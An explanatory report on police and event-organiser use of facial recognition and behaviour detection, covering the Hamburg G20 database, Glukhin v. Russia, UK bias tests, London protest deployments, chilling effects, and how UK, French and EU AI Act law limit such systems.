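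In guidance published by British Columbia's commissioner, OIPC, Canadian privacy commissioners said that organisers in Toronto and Vancouver should destroy footage once it had served its safety purpose. Organisers should not keep or share it to expand facial recognition databases or improve AI.

Ranking Digital Rights' investigation gives no example of ICE using face data from a World Cup venue. This is only weak evidence that it didn't happen, because a request for such data might well stay secret. Even if it never happened, fear of it could have kept people away, and records of data requests would not show that harm.

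### Whether fans can refuse

Operators who offer entry by facial recognition usually say that fans have consented to it. Ranking Digital Rights objects that fans who refuse typically have to use a slower queue or a more complicated procedure. This was probably a minor issue at the World Cup, since fans ordinarily entered with a ticket on their phone. It matters much more at stadiums that use face gates every week.

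A slightly slower queue doesn't make consent meaningless, since people often accept a small inconvenience to protect their privacy. But the operator decides how slow the queue is. Suppose 4,000 people in a crowd of 40,000 refuse the face check, and the stadium reserves four of its 100 gates for them. Each of those gates has to admit 1,000 people, while each face gate admits 375. If checking a ticket by hand also takes longer, some of those 4,000 will miss the kick-off, and many will enrol in the face check before the next match.

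The Spanish and French regulators who considered digital tickets a less intrusive alternative were also sceptical of relying on fans' consent to face checks at the gate. According to Privacy International's summary of their decisions, consent was inadequate where fans felt pressure to take part or knew much less than the club about how the system worked. The Spanish authority fined the football club Osasuna over its biometric entry system.

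Clubs will find it hard to answer both objections. Fans cannot freely consent if there is no other way in, but if another way in works well, the club will struggle to show that it needs their faces at all. A club could reply that an adult who prefers the faster gate should be allowed to use it, much as people unlock their phones by face. This argument is reasonable when the template stays on the fan's own phone, but weaker when the club keeps a central collection, because fans who agreed to a ticket check may later be included in a police search, as they were at Palmeiras.

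Some people also have no chance to agree before the camera films them. FIFA acknowledged in the notice for its hotel clubs that the system might process the face of an unregistered companion, or of anyone else in the camera's view. A sign at the door is little help if people are already in view when they read it. The operator could avoid this by placing the camera in a separate lane, or by having it take a picture only when a guest presses a button.

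In Brazil, an adult who refuses to register can go to a smaller ground or watch the match on television. The law requires the check, so clubs don't need to pretend that fans have consented. This is more honest than an "optional" system with four ordinary gates, but fans depend entirely on the legislature and the courts to limit what clubs and police do with their pictures.

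## Identifying people at summits and protests

A face match at a demonstration can reveal what someone thinks about immigration, a war or the government, while one at a football ground shows little more than that they were there. European data protection law gives extra protection to information about political opinions and to biometric data, and facial recognition at a protest can produce both. The police may make the record to find someone who threw a bottle, but an employer or a later government could want it for other reasons.

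Police photographed demonstrators long before facial recognition software existed, but somebody had to watch the film and recognise the faces. Software now does most of that work, so police can follow one person or many through several days of video. A record that someone was at a march can be misleading about whether they supported it, because reporters and commuters walk through marches and some people come only to heckle.

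### How Hamburg's police built a face database

The leaders of the G20 countries met in Hamburg in July 2017. Large crowds demonstrated, and some people rioted, burning cars and looting shops. The police set up a special commission called "Black Bloc", after the protest tactic of dressing in black and covering one's face.

Most of what is known about its methods comes from the city's data protection commissioner, whose office is called HmbBfDI. According to HmbBfDI's *Einsatz der Gesichtserkennungssoftware „Videmo 360“ durch die Polizei Hamburg* (2018), the commission held about 100 terabytes of pictures and video by August 2018. It had loaded about 17 terabytes, or 31,637 files, into a German program called Videmo 360. The files came from four sources:

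- the police's own film and photographs
- surveillance cameras at eight suburban railway stations
- an upload portal for the public, run by the federal criminal police
- the internet and the media.

The station video covered long periods, such as noon on 6 July to the evening of 10 July at Landungsbrücken, a station by the harbour. Nobody reviewed the video before loading it into the database, so a person could end up there just by taking a train that weekend.

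The public portal received 14,334 files in the ten days it was open. Officers deleted more than 4,500 that had nothing to do with the summit, including pornography. They kept a file if it came from roughly the right place and time, even if it showed no crime. The police also had 83.6 terabytes from underground stations, which they left out because copying and analysing it would have taken too long.

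Loading the files began in November 2017 and took eight weeks. The software found the faces in each file, converted them into templates as a live system does, and stored each template with the file name and time. The police could not say how many people were in the database.

Searches began in March 2018. An analyst who saw somebody apparently committing an offence first asked the prosecutors for permission to search. The analyst then looked for other pictures of the same person, for example among photographs of people detained at the summit, and linked them. The software compared these faces with the whole database in about ten minutes. The analyst removed the wrong results, added the right ones to the suspect's file and searched again, usually until nothing new appeared. One suspect's file could grow to more than 2,000 pictures.

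### How many suspects it identified

The searches had identified four people by late 2018. *Face recognition after G20* (2019) reports that the police had run 782 searches by September 2019, including 92 after the commissioner ordered them to delete the database. They had therefore run about 690 searches before the order, or roughly 170 for each person identified.

This is a low number, but naming people was only one purpose. The database contained faces without names, and the police had not connected it to any other database. They learned some names only because police film happened to show identity cards during checks. More often, the police wanted to know what a suspect had done before and after an offence, whether they had committed others, and whether anything in the film cleared them. The police said they had linked several suspects to further offences and used the results to support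 arrest warrants. They gave no figure for convictions that depended on the software.

The software also could not reliably detect covered faces, and the people the commission was named after cover theirs. Most peaceful demonstrators and railway passengers do not, so they were easier to put in the database than many of the rioters.

### The deletion order and the court case

The commissioner, Johannes Caspar, ordered the police to delete the templates on 18 December 2018. He objected to the police measuring every face in the video, but allowed them to keep and watch the video itself. In his view, measuring the faces was a separate and more serious intrusion because it let the police reconstruct a person's movements, social contacts and attendance at demonstrations. The police had stored the faces of thousands of people for months without telling them, although they were not suspected of anything.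 HmbBfDI argued that such a step needed a specific law that limited the offences, material and period covered and required a judge's approval. German law had only general clauses on investigating crime and handling sensitive data.

Caspar also warned that people might avoid even peaceful demonstrations if they feared that the police would store their faces in searchable form. He supported this with legal reasoning but gave no evidence that anyone in Hamburg had stayed away.

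The police replied that the software only helped them use evidence they had obtained lawfully. A city government representative said that just watching all the video would have taken more than 60 years.

The city's interior authority sued, and the Hamburg administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht) ruled in its favour on 23 October 2019 (*17 K 203/19*). The court found that the commissioner had judged uses he considered possible instead of what the police were actually doing, which was running individual searches for suspects with the prosecutors' approval. It thought that the general clause on sensitive data provided a legal basis, and that the software was strictly necessary because human viewers would have needed years. It also held that a commissioner could not set aside an act of parliament by calling it too vague.

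The court was right that there was no evidence of the police compiling lists of demonstrators, but some of the limits it relied on were rather informal. A prosecutor told the court that he had told the police to search only in cases of medium or serious crime, but he had never put this in writing. Nor had the police drawn up the formal order that normally sets out the purpose of such a database. Caspar argued that the limits should not depend on the goodwill of the people using the database, and the court didn't really answer this argument.

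The Hamburg police deleted the facial database in spring 2020, while the commissioner was seeking permission to appeal. *Polizei Hamburg* (2020) reported the deletion on 28 May. The police said they no longer needed the templates for the G20 investigations, according to Identity Week's *Hamburg deletes facial database for G20*. The commissioner had also criticised how the police logged access to the data.

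An appeal court then allowed the appeal, but there was nothing left to delete. It closed the case in May 2023, which left the 2019 judgment without effect (HmbBfDI, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023*, 2024). The interior authority had to pay the costs because the court considered its remaining claim inadmissible. The case therefore produced no final ruling on whether the database was legal.

### Searches that start with names

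A search produces many more names if the police compare the faces with identity records. After riots in Delhi in February 2020, which followed months of protest over a citizenship law, India's home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that facial recognition had identified more than 1,100 people. The police had used voter and driving-licence records, among other government data. The total is far higher than Hamburg's four names, but Shah gave no figure for mistakes, so the method's accuracy can't be judged from it.

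Official results from more recent summits are scarce. Before the G20 summit in New Delhi in September 2023, Indian newspapers listed facial recognition among the security measures, but the police do not seem to have published how many faces they scanned or whom they found. Hamburg remains the best-documented summit, largely because a regulator with access to the files publicly disagreed with the police.

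### Nikolay Glukhin's protest in the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was being prosecuted for taking part in peaceful protests. The figure held a sign about the case. Glukhin was alone, and nobody reported any disruption.

Police officers monitoring the internet found pictures of Glukhin's protest on a public Telegram channel. A week after the protest, they arrested him in the metro. He said they told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly assembled" object.

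In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and freedom of expression. Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The court accepted that they had used it, because there was no other obvious explanation for how they had found him so quickly and the government did not clearly deny it. It concluded that the police had probably used the software twice, first to identify him from pictures of his protest and then to locate him in the metro.

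The judges objected to using such an intrusive method against a peaceful protester accused of a minor offence, but they did not prohibit facial recognition in general. Russia had left the Council of Europe by the time of the ruling, so Glukhin was unlikely to receive the compensation the judges awarded.

The case is a useful comparison with Hamburg because the software apparently identified the right man, and there was no bystander to confuse him with. A more accurate system would only have made it easier to punish him for carrying a cardboard figure.

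### How accurate database searches are

In Britain, police can take a picture from a protest and search for the face in the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind these searches, made by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory used still photographs of the volunteers from its tests of live systems, and the same set of about 180,000 custody images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

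A search returns a list of the most similar faces. Without a match threshold, the software put the right person at the top in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but it also returned a list of wrong names when the right person wasn't in the database. Applying a threshold shortens the list and sometimes leaves it empty.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | Asian | Black | White | Black female |
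|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At the 0.80 setting, when the laboratory searched for people who were not in the database, the software returned at least one candidate in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. These widely reported figures do not measure how often police wrongly identify people. Morning Star's *Tests reveals racial bias in police facial recognition technology* also described the software as checking people walking past cameras, but the test used still pictures.

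A false match usually puts at risk someone in the database who looks like the person in the picture. That could be a woman the police once arrested and released, who was nowhere near the protest. At a match threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to produce a false candidate as a search for a white woman.

At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found only 87% of the Black people it should have found, compared with 91% of white people and 98% of Asian people. Raising the threshold therefore removed the racial difference in false positives but exposed one in missed matches, though missing a suspect usually does less harm to an innocent person than a false match does.

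The National Physical Laboratory points out that the choice of pictures to search for can affect who appears among the candidates more than the algorithm does. But its figures show that the algorithm also has a large effect. If the pictures matched the mix of people arrested in England and Wales, about 7% would show Asian men, but at a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the top false candidates.

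The test was probably easier than identifying people at a protest would be. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, while a picture from a protest may be a blurred still of someone half turned away. The national database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which makes false matches more likely.

The laboratory did not say which threshold the police used. In December 2025 The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. It is impossible to tell how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven in every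 100 correct matches, though the loss would be greater with poor pictures.

Officials replied that a trained user and an investigating officer must both look at every possible match, Morning Star reported. The Home Office also said that in early 2026 it would test a replacement algorithm with "no statistically significant bias". A human check helps, but the early British trials of live facial recognition showed that officers often accept a wrong match once software has suggested it.

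### The first deployment at a London protest

The Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition at a protest on 16 May 2026, during a Unite the Kingdom march. The march was part of a series of anti-immigration protests led by the activist Tommy Robinson. Another major demonstration in central London and the FA Cup final at Wembley took place the same day. The force deployed about 4,000 officers and warned of extremism and hate crime, according to Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026).

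Some reports called this the first use at any British protest. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026), for example, refers to a first "at a protest setting". It was the first only in London, because South Wales Police had used a camera van outside an arms fair in Cardiff in March 2018 while people were demonstrating there. One of the demonstrators, Ed Bridges, later took the force to court.

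According to the London force's log, the cameras were at King's Cross, a major railway station some distance from the centre of the march. They scanned about 13,100 faces and raised three alerts, all correct, which led to three arrests. Many of those scanned were probably ordinary travellers, and the log does not show whether the three people arrested were going to the march.

The cameras led to three arrests, or one per 4,400 faces, about half the rate at Notting Hill Carnival that August. With so few arrests, the difference could easily be chance. The force was able to scan people on their way to a protest without wrongly stopping anyone, but there is no evidence in the results that the cameras made the march safer.

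The watch-list was about as long as an ordinary one, as were the force's lists for other events. It may have included people still wanted for violence at the previous Unite the Kingdom march, but the great majority of its entries cannot have been connected to the protest. The force justified the operation by the risk of disorder, but the list was designed mainly to find people wanted for other things.

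### The charge of selective use

The deployment followed an argument about the previous march, a Unite the Kingdom rally that drew more than 110,000 people to London in September 2025. Police did not use facial recognition there, although they had used it at Carnival three weeks earlier. Critics asked why police had used it at a celebration of Caribbean culture but not at a far-right rally.

Mark Rowley, the head of the Met Police, denied a double standard and said the force had never used the technology at a protest (Jaffer, *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition*). He also said there was no "intelligence basis" for using it at the rally (Biometric Update, *London police face questions after not deploying LFR at far-right rally*). Police made 24 arrests there for offences including violent disorder and assault.

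Rowley's two explanations are rather different. A policy of keeping cameras away from protests would protect political opinion whoever was marching, while a decision based on intelligence could go either way. Eight months later, the force chose to use the cameras. The violence in 2025 may well have given it the intelligence it lacked before. But the force does not publish such intelligence, so neither side can check whether it applies the same standard to Carnival, an anti-immigration march and a pro-Palestinian one.

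*England* (2026), by the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, also links the May deployment with the Unite the Kingdom march. Some marchers may therefore feel singled out, just as some Carnival-goers did. Using the cameras at every large protest would be more even-handed, but it would mean scanning far more people because of where they chose to demonstrate. Big Brother Watch objects to any such use and warns that Britain risks becoming "a nation of suspects". The force could reduce suspicion of bias without scanning more people by publishing its criteria for protests in advance and explaining each decision afterwards.

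### Whether surveillance keeps people away

The most frequently cited evidence is the survey in the 2019 report that Garbett used when she objected to cameras at Carnival. The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body set up by the city's mayor, asked just over 1,000 Londoners whether they would stay away from events where they knew the police were using live facial recognition. Among those aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would.

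These answers do not mean that a crowd would lose 38% of its young people. The question concerned events in general, and some respondents might never have gone to one anyway. In addition, Sheeran and Webb (2016) reviewed research on many kinds of behaviour and estimated that people act on their intentions about half the time. Someone who dislikes the cameras may still go if their friends are going or if they care enough about the cause.

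Interviews give a better idea of how surveillance deters people. In research on Zimbabwe and Uganda published in 2023 and 2024, Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and their colleagues interviewed activists, journalists, lawyers and others. Some said fear of surveillance had made them avoid meetings, change how they communicated or trust fewer people. But the researchers chose people who were likely to be watched, in countries where opponents of the government face arrest or violence, so the accounts show that surveillance can deter people, but not how many it would deter in London or Hamburg.

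There is some evidence that awareness of surveillance changes behaviour online. Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Readers give up little by avoiding an article, though, while a protester may feel that staying at home is a defeat.

The closest study of actual protests, *AI-tocracy* (2023) by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, compared local records of unrest in China with police purchases of facial recognition software. Police generally bought more after unrest, so a simple comparison would make the software appear to cause protests. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what the police have already bought. Weather that normally encourages protest led to a smaller increase in unrest where police had already bought more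 of the software.

This is fairly strong evidence that facial recognition can suppress protest, at least where protesters expect punishment. However, it measures the number of incidents, not attendance, and part of the effect may come from police arresting organisers beforehand. A British marcher who expects the police to delete their facial template within a second has much less to fear than a Chinese marcher.

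Surveillance may also change how people protest without reducing turnout. In Hong Kong in 2019, huge crowds continued to march despite widespread fear of facial recognition. Many wore masks, and some pulled down "smart" lamp posts that they suspected of using it. If cameras lead peaceful protesters to cover their faces, police will find it harder to tell them from people who intend violence.

Supporters of the cameras reply that safer events may attract people who would otherwise stay at home. A family might go to Carnival if they believed the police were catching people wanted for stabbings, and a member of a minority might feel safer joining a protest that violent opponents had threatened to attack. The Ethics Panel's survey offers some support for this, since about half of respondents said the technology would make them feel safer. However, like statements about staying away, these answers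 do not measure actual attendance.

No published study seems to have measured either effect at a British event. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 Unite the Kingdom marches would not settle the question, because turnout also depends on the weather, the news and the organisers. A randomised trial at concerts could measure the effect on crime and also count the ticket holders who did not attend. However, protests have no tickets, and their participants have different fears.

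Even an accurate attendance count could miss the main harm of cameras at a protest. Suppose the cameras keep 1,000 people away and reassure another 1,000 enough to come. Turnout is unchanged, but the missing people may be asylum seekers, civil servants or others with more to lose if someone identifies them. A concert organiser might reasonably accept that exchange, but at a demonstration the people who stay away lose a chance to be heard, and the newcomers may not share their views.

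## What the law allows

The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds Britain and every EU country, protects privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. Governments may interfere with these rights, but a court will ask whether the interference has a clear basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, is necessary and proportionate, and leaves people a remedy. Facial recognition can fail these tests even when it is accurate. Russia lost the Glukhin case although Moscow's cameras had apparently found the right man.

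In Britain, police forces write their own policies on live facial recognition and the courts check them. France passed a law on behaviour detection before the Paris Olympics. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions.

### Is there a clear legal basis?

No British act of parliament deals specifically with live facial recognition. The police rely on their general common-law duty to prevent and detect crime. Courts have accepted this because a camera doesn't touch anyone or enter their home. Parliament has made specific rules for DNA and fingerprints, as the Home Office points out in its *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025). Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) argues that faces need specific rules too.

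Under the Convention, police need both a general power and published rules that limit how officers use it. Ed Bridges, who had demonstrated outside the Cardiff arms fair, won his case on this point in 2020. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police left too much to individual officers. Officers could add "other persons where intelligence is required" to a watchlist, which could mean almost anyone, and they had no written criteria for choosing where to place the cameras. The court also criticised the force for not checking properly whether the software was biased. But it did not prohibit the technology, so forces could respond by writing better rules.

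Shaun Thompson, whom the London system had mistaken for his brother, challenged the Metropolitan Police's 2024 policy together with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the policy let officers put cameras in almost any busy place. Their expert, a professor of operational research, estimated that 85% of the force's area counted as a crime hotspot or a route to one. After the police objected that he had included back gardens and the Thames, he counted only roads and paths and got 62%. The force estimated that it could really place cameras in only 7.6%.

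In April 2026 Holgate and Farbey ruled for the police and refused to admit the expert's reports. In their view, a rule can cover most of a city without being arbitrary, and a rule that covers one street can still leave everything to an officer's whim. The London policy allows cameras only in three situations:

- at hotspots for crime or missing people
- to protect critical infrastructure, or a public event that intelligence suggests is under threat
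- where specific intelligence suggests that a particular listed person will be.

At an event, the cameras must be inside the site, within about 300 metres of its boundary, or near the closest transport stops. The judges thought these limits, together with the rules on watch-lists and proportionality, controlled officers' discretion well enough. They contrasted the policy with an old stop-and-search power that police could use on a hunch and that the European Court of Human Rights had found unlawful.

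The ruling concerned only London's policy, although The Record reported that it allowed live facial recognition nationwide. A police force with vaguer rules could still lose in court. The ruling is also weaker support for cameras at events than it may seem. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) notes that the claimants did not challenge the use of cameras at major public events as such. Their barrister accepted that cameras might be justified at football stadiums. In the Bridges case, he had proposed limiting them to places such as airports and large public gatherings.

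France's behaviour-detection trial had a firmer basis because parliament set the limits in article 10 of the Olympics law. Parliament adopted the law on 12 April 2023, and more than 60 members of the lower house referred it to the Constitutional Council five days later, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). The Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, approved article 10 with one reservation, and the law was enacted on 19 May. The Council also allowed the government to list the detectable events by decree, provided it first consulted the data protection authority, CNIL.

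The AI Act doesn't give the police any power to use live facial recognition. A country that wants to use the exceptions must first pass its own law, and may make it stricter than the Act.

### Is the aim legitimate?

Public safety and crime prevention are legitimate aims, so governments rarely lose on this point. The three legal systems differ in how closely they require the use of the software to be tied to those aims.

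French prefects, the state's representatives in each département, could approve behaviour detection only for sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A risk of theft or vandalism was not enough. The members of parliament objected that article 10 was too broad because it covered events unrelated to the Olympics, but the Council accepted the wider scope. The article did cover such events, but crowd crushes can also happen at ordinary concerts and matches.

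The AI Act allows police to use live facial recognition only to:

- search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- find someone suspected or convicted of one of a list of serious offences, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

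London's policy ties the watchlist to the purpose of using the cameras much more loosely than the AI Act does. The police need intelligence of a likely threat before they can use the cameras at an event, but they may then look for anyone wanted by the courts, even people unconnected to the threat. Under the AI Act, they would need a permitted reason for each person.

### Is the measure necessary?

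A measure is not necessary if a less intrusive one would work equally well. London's authorising officers must consider alternatives, and the AI Act requires live facial recognition to be "strictly necessary". Under the Act, police may use it only to confirm the identity of people they are specifically targeting, and must consider how much harm would probably occur without it.

Nobody can reliably compare cameras with extra officers, because no published study shows which protects an event better. London's policy lets officers rely partly on "operational experience". The claimants called this too vague, but the judges took it to mean the knowledge of the force as a whole rather than one officer's instinct. That knowledge is a reasonable guide to where crime happens, but it is less useful for deciding whether facial recognition is the best response.

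The judges did not have to decide that question. They said it was not for the court to decide whether long watch-lists were effective policing. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues more broadly that the case's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

Behaviour detection is easier to justify as necessary, because a few dozen people cannot watch SNCF's 70,000 cameras. But that argument supports only the functions that work, so the software's errors in the French trial are also a legal problem.

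### Is it proportionate?

Bridges won his case but lost on proportionality. The Court of Appeal considered the effect on him negligible, because he was not on the watch-list, nobody stopped him and the system would have deleted his data almost at once. It added that the effect did not carry more weight just because many other people experienced it too.

That reasoning is fairly convincing for shoppers, who lose very little individually or together, but less so for a demonstration. If cameras keep a tenth of the marchers at home, the march is weaker, and a court that looks at one marcher at a time will miss this harm. The Metropolitan Police's policy is more cautious than the Court of Appeal on this point, stating that the more people a deployment affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate.

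Thompson and Carlo did not argue proportionality, so their case did not decide whether the police were right to scan the crowd at Notting Hill Carnival. The evidence included an analysis of 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025 by a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. The cameras scanned about 1.7 million faces, and the average watchlist had 15,537 entries. Positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the number of entries on the watchlist. The average deployment therefore scanned about 13,000 faces and produced about nine positive identifications.

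The Commission accepted that police could use the technology responsibly, but said they needed a stronger justification at protests. Carlo told the court that she decided not to join a republican demonstration at the Coronation after the police announced the cameras, and also avoided Carnival. She campaigns against the technology, so her choices are weak evidence of how most people behave.

The London policy requires officers to consider whether cameras will deter people from protesting, and the judges regarded this as an effective safeguard. But officers can consider the risk and still go ahead, and nobody outside the force has to approve their decision. Less than four weeks after the ruling, the force used the cameras at a protest for the first time.

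The judgment is weakest on long watch-lists. The judges reasoned that if a list contains some people the cameras may be used to find, adding others intrudes no further on innocent passers-by. The cameras do scan every face whatever the length of the list, but false alerts rise in proportion to the number of pictures on it, so a longer list makes an innocent person more likely to be stopped. Some lists were exactly the same size, so the judges also thought the force might have used the same list at different places. They reached no conclusion because the claimants had not properly raised the point.

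They said much the same about race. A discriminatory policy could be unlawful, but the claimants' barrister had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk. Someone with better evidence could still bring that case.

In France, the Constitutional Council started from the fact that the cameras were already there. The software did not change how they collected pictures, but it could extract far more information from them, so the Conseil constitutionnel's *Communiqué de presse, Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) said the law had to contain special safeguards. It relied mainly on these:

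- The software could not use facial recognition, biometric identification or biometric data, or link automatically to other personal data.
- It could only draw attention to an event on the list. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about a person.
- People had to stay in control of the software, be able to check its criteria, and correct bias and misuse.
- The prefect had to give reasons in writing and specify the operator, event, area and duration. An authorisation could last no more than a month and was renewable only if the conditions still applied.

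As written, the law allowed a prefect to end an authorisation when the reasons for it no longer applied, but the Council's reservation requires the prefect to end it immediately in that case.

The members of parliament argued that the software threatened freedom of movement and the right to demonstrate, and that it could not work without biometric data. Five associations made a similar argument about biometric data in their submission. The Council responded by telling the government to choose only events that software could detect without such data. It was judging the text of a law, so it did not test whether any product met this condition.

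The committee that evaluated the trial found that, as operators ran it in practice, it did not infringe civil liberties, but the committee had reservations about public information and discrimination. The software tended to mistake homeless people for abandoned objects, which shows why discrimination is a concern even when a system does not identify anyone.

### Do people know, and can they challenge it?

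The Metropolitan Police should announce deployments on its website and other channels such as social media, unless the matter is urgent or an announcement would compromise intelligence. At the site, it must use marked vehicles and put signs outside the area where the cameras can recognise faces. Carlo said that the signs were inadequate and that the online notices didn't make clear where the cameras would be. The judges said this complaint was about how the police applied the policy, while the case was only about the policy itself.

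Notice of the cameras is of limited use if people cannot avoid them. Carlo had seen officers stop passers-by who covered their faces. She said one officer admitted that covering up was legal but called it suspicious. The court did not admit this evidence, so it has not decided whether police may treat trying to avoid a scan as a reason to stop someone.

French organisers also had to inform the public beforehand, unless circumstances prevented this or doing so would defeat the purpose. The interior ministry had to provide general information as well. A notice is arguably more important for behaviour detection than for facial recognition, because people who see an ordinary camera cannot tell that software is analysing the picture.

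Anyone who objected could ask an urgent-applications judge at an administrative court to suspend the authorisation. For a one-evening concert, this is the only court remedy likely to come in time, but people can use it only if they learn of the authorisation early enough.

Thompson's experience shows that a British claim can lead to a settlement and a new policy without a judgment. He first sued over the policy in force when officers stopped him. The police replaced that policy while the case was under way and agreed to pay him a settlement. The claim he lost in 2026 concerned only the new policy.

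Carlo said she and Thompson planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Big Brother Watch has asked for donations in *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*. There seems to be no published decision yet on whether the appeal can go ahead.

The AI Act relies more on checks before the cameras start. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. They must also report each use to the data protection authority. These checks help people who never find out that a camera scanned them and so cannot complain.

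### A threat against a football final

Suppose police in an EU country receive credible intelligence that a group plans to attack a specific final. They have pictures of 12 suspects and ask to use live facial recognition around the stadium. They also want to add 3,000 people with unpaid fines to the watchlist, because the cameras will already be running.

If the country has passed the necessary law, a judge could approve the search for the 12 under the exception for terrorist threats. The police would have to show why each person is a suspect. The judge would limit the search to certain streets and hours, perhaps from when the gates open until the crowd has left.

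The judge should refuse to add the other 3,000 people, who have unpaid fines. An unpaid fine doesn't threaten anyone's life, and most fines are for offences far too minor to be on the Act's list. If a few of the 3,000 were also wanted for armed robbery, the police could ask to add those people individually on that ground.

A shorter watchlist also produces fewer false alerts. At the error rate from the National Physical Laboratory's 2022 street test, scanning 80,000 spectators against a list of 12 people has less than a 2% chance of producing any false alert, while a list of 3,012 would produce about four. If 30 of the people with unpaid fines attended, the system would also raise about 27 correct alerts, and officers might be dealing with one of these when an attacker walked past.

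The table shows that London's policy could lead to a different result. The comparison is with a hypothetical EU country that has used all the exceptions in the AI Act.

| Person at the final | AI Act | London's policy for events |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 12 suspects | Yes | Yes |
| Someone wanted by a court for rape | Yes, if the maximum sentence is at least four years | Yes |
| A missing child | Yes | Only with specific intelligence that the child will be there |
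| Someone wanted by a court over an unpaid fine | No | Yes |
| A fan whom a court has banned from the area | Not for the ban alone | Yes, if breaking the ban could lead to arrest |
| Someone who finished a terrorism sentence and is not suspected of anything | Not for the conviction alone | Yes |

Statewatch advises Britain against copying the AI Act, and its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The criticism has some merit, because the Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, and a government could try to classify protecting a final as national security. Police could also search recordings after the match, under looser rules. But the Act would make it harder than London's policy does to add thousands of unrelated people to a live search.

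### What the AI Act does not ban

The ban covers software that identifies people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database. Behaviour detection usually doesn't use a database of people or identify anyone, so it probably falls outside the ban. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than data protection law does, because it doesn't require the data to be capable of uniquely identifying someone. Critics could therefore argue that software which analyses bodies and movements uses biometric data. But counting people or watching a closed riverbank is not identification. In most cases, national law and data protection law will matter more.

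The ban also doesn't cover face verification at a stadium gate or searches that a club runs for its own purposes rather than for law enforcement. Clubs like Brøndby still have to comply with data protection law.

The Act bans software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, but only in workplaces and education, and with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Legislators doubted the science and worried that employees and students depend too much on their employers and schools to refuse. The scientific doubts apply equally to spectators. Spectators are freer to refuse, although someone who has travelled to a final would find it hard to turn back at the gate to avoid a scan.

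Oddly, this ban would prohibit a system like VibraImage from scoring the stewards at a checkpoint for aggression, but not from scoring the spectators in the same picture. Another part of the Act bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. This might apply to some intent screening, depending largely on what other evidence the operator used.

The Act classifies emotion recognition at events as high-risk, along with most remote biometric identification that it does not ban. High-risk systems need risk management, records, accuracy testing and human oversight. At least two people must normally confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. Systems that search recordings are also high-risk, and police who use them to search for a suspect must request approval within 48 hours, except when they are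 first trying to identify someone from facts directly linked to an offence.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but changes to the Act that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, many of the rules for permitted systems will not apply, although the ban on live police use is already in force.

### Britain's planned law

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced that it would legislate on police use of facial recognition after all. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent tests for bias, a legal code of practice and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. A separate code would cover businesses. Police forces use different match thresholds, which shows the need for common rules. Biometric Update reported that the English and Scottish biometrics commissioners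 had both complained about gaps in the law.

According to the announcement, police could use facial recognition only when they "believe wanted people could be present in an area". This would be a very weak limit at a mass event, because in a crowd of 80,000 it is almost always reasonable to believe that somebody is wanted for something. A rule requiring officers to say whom they expected, and why, would be much closer to the AI Act.

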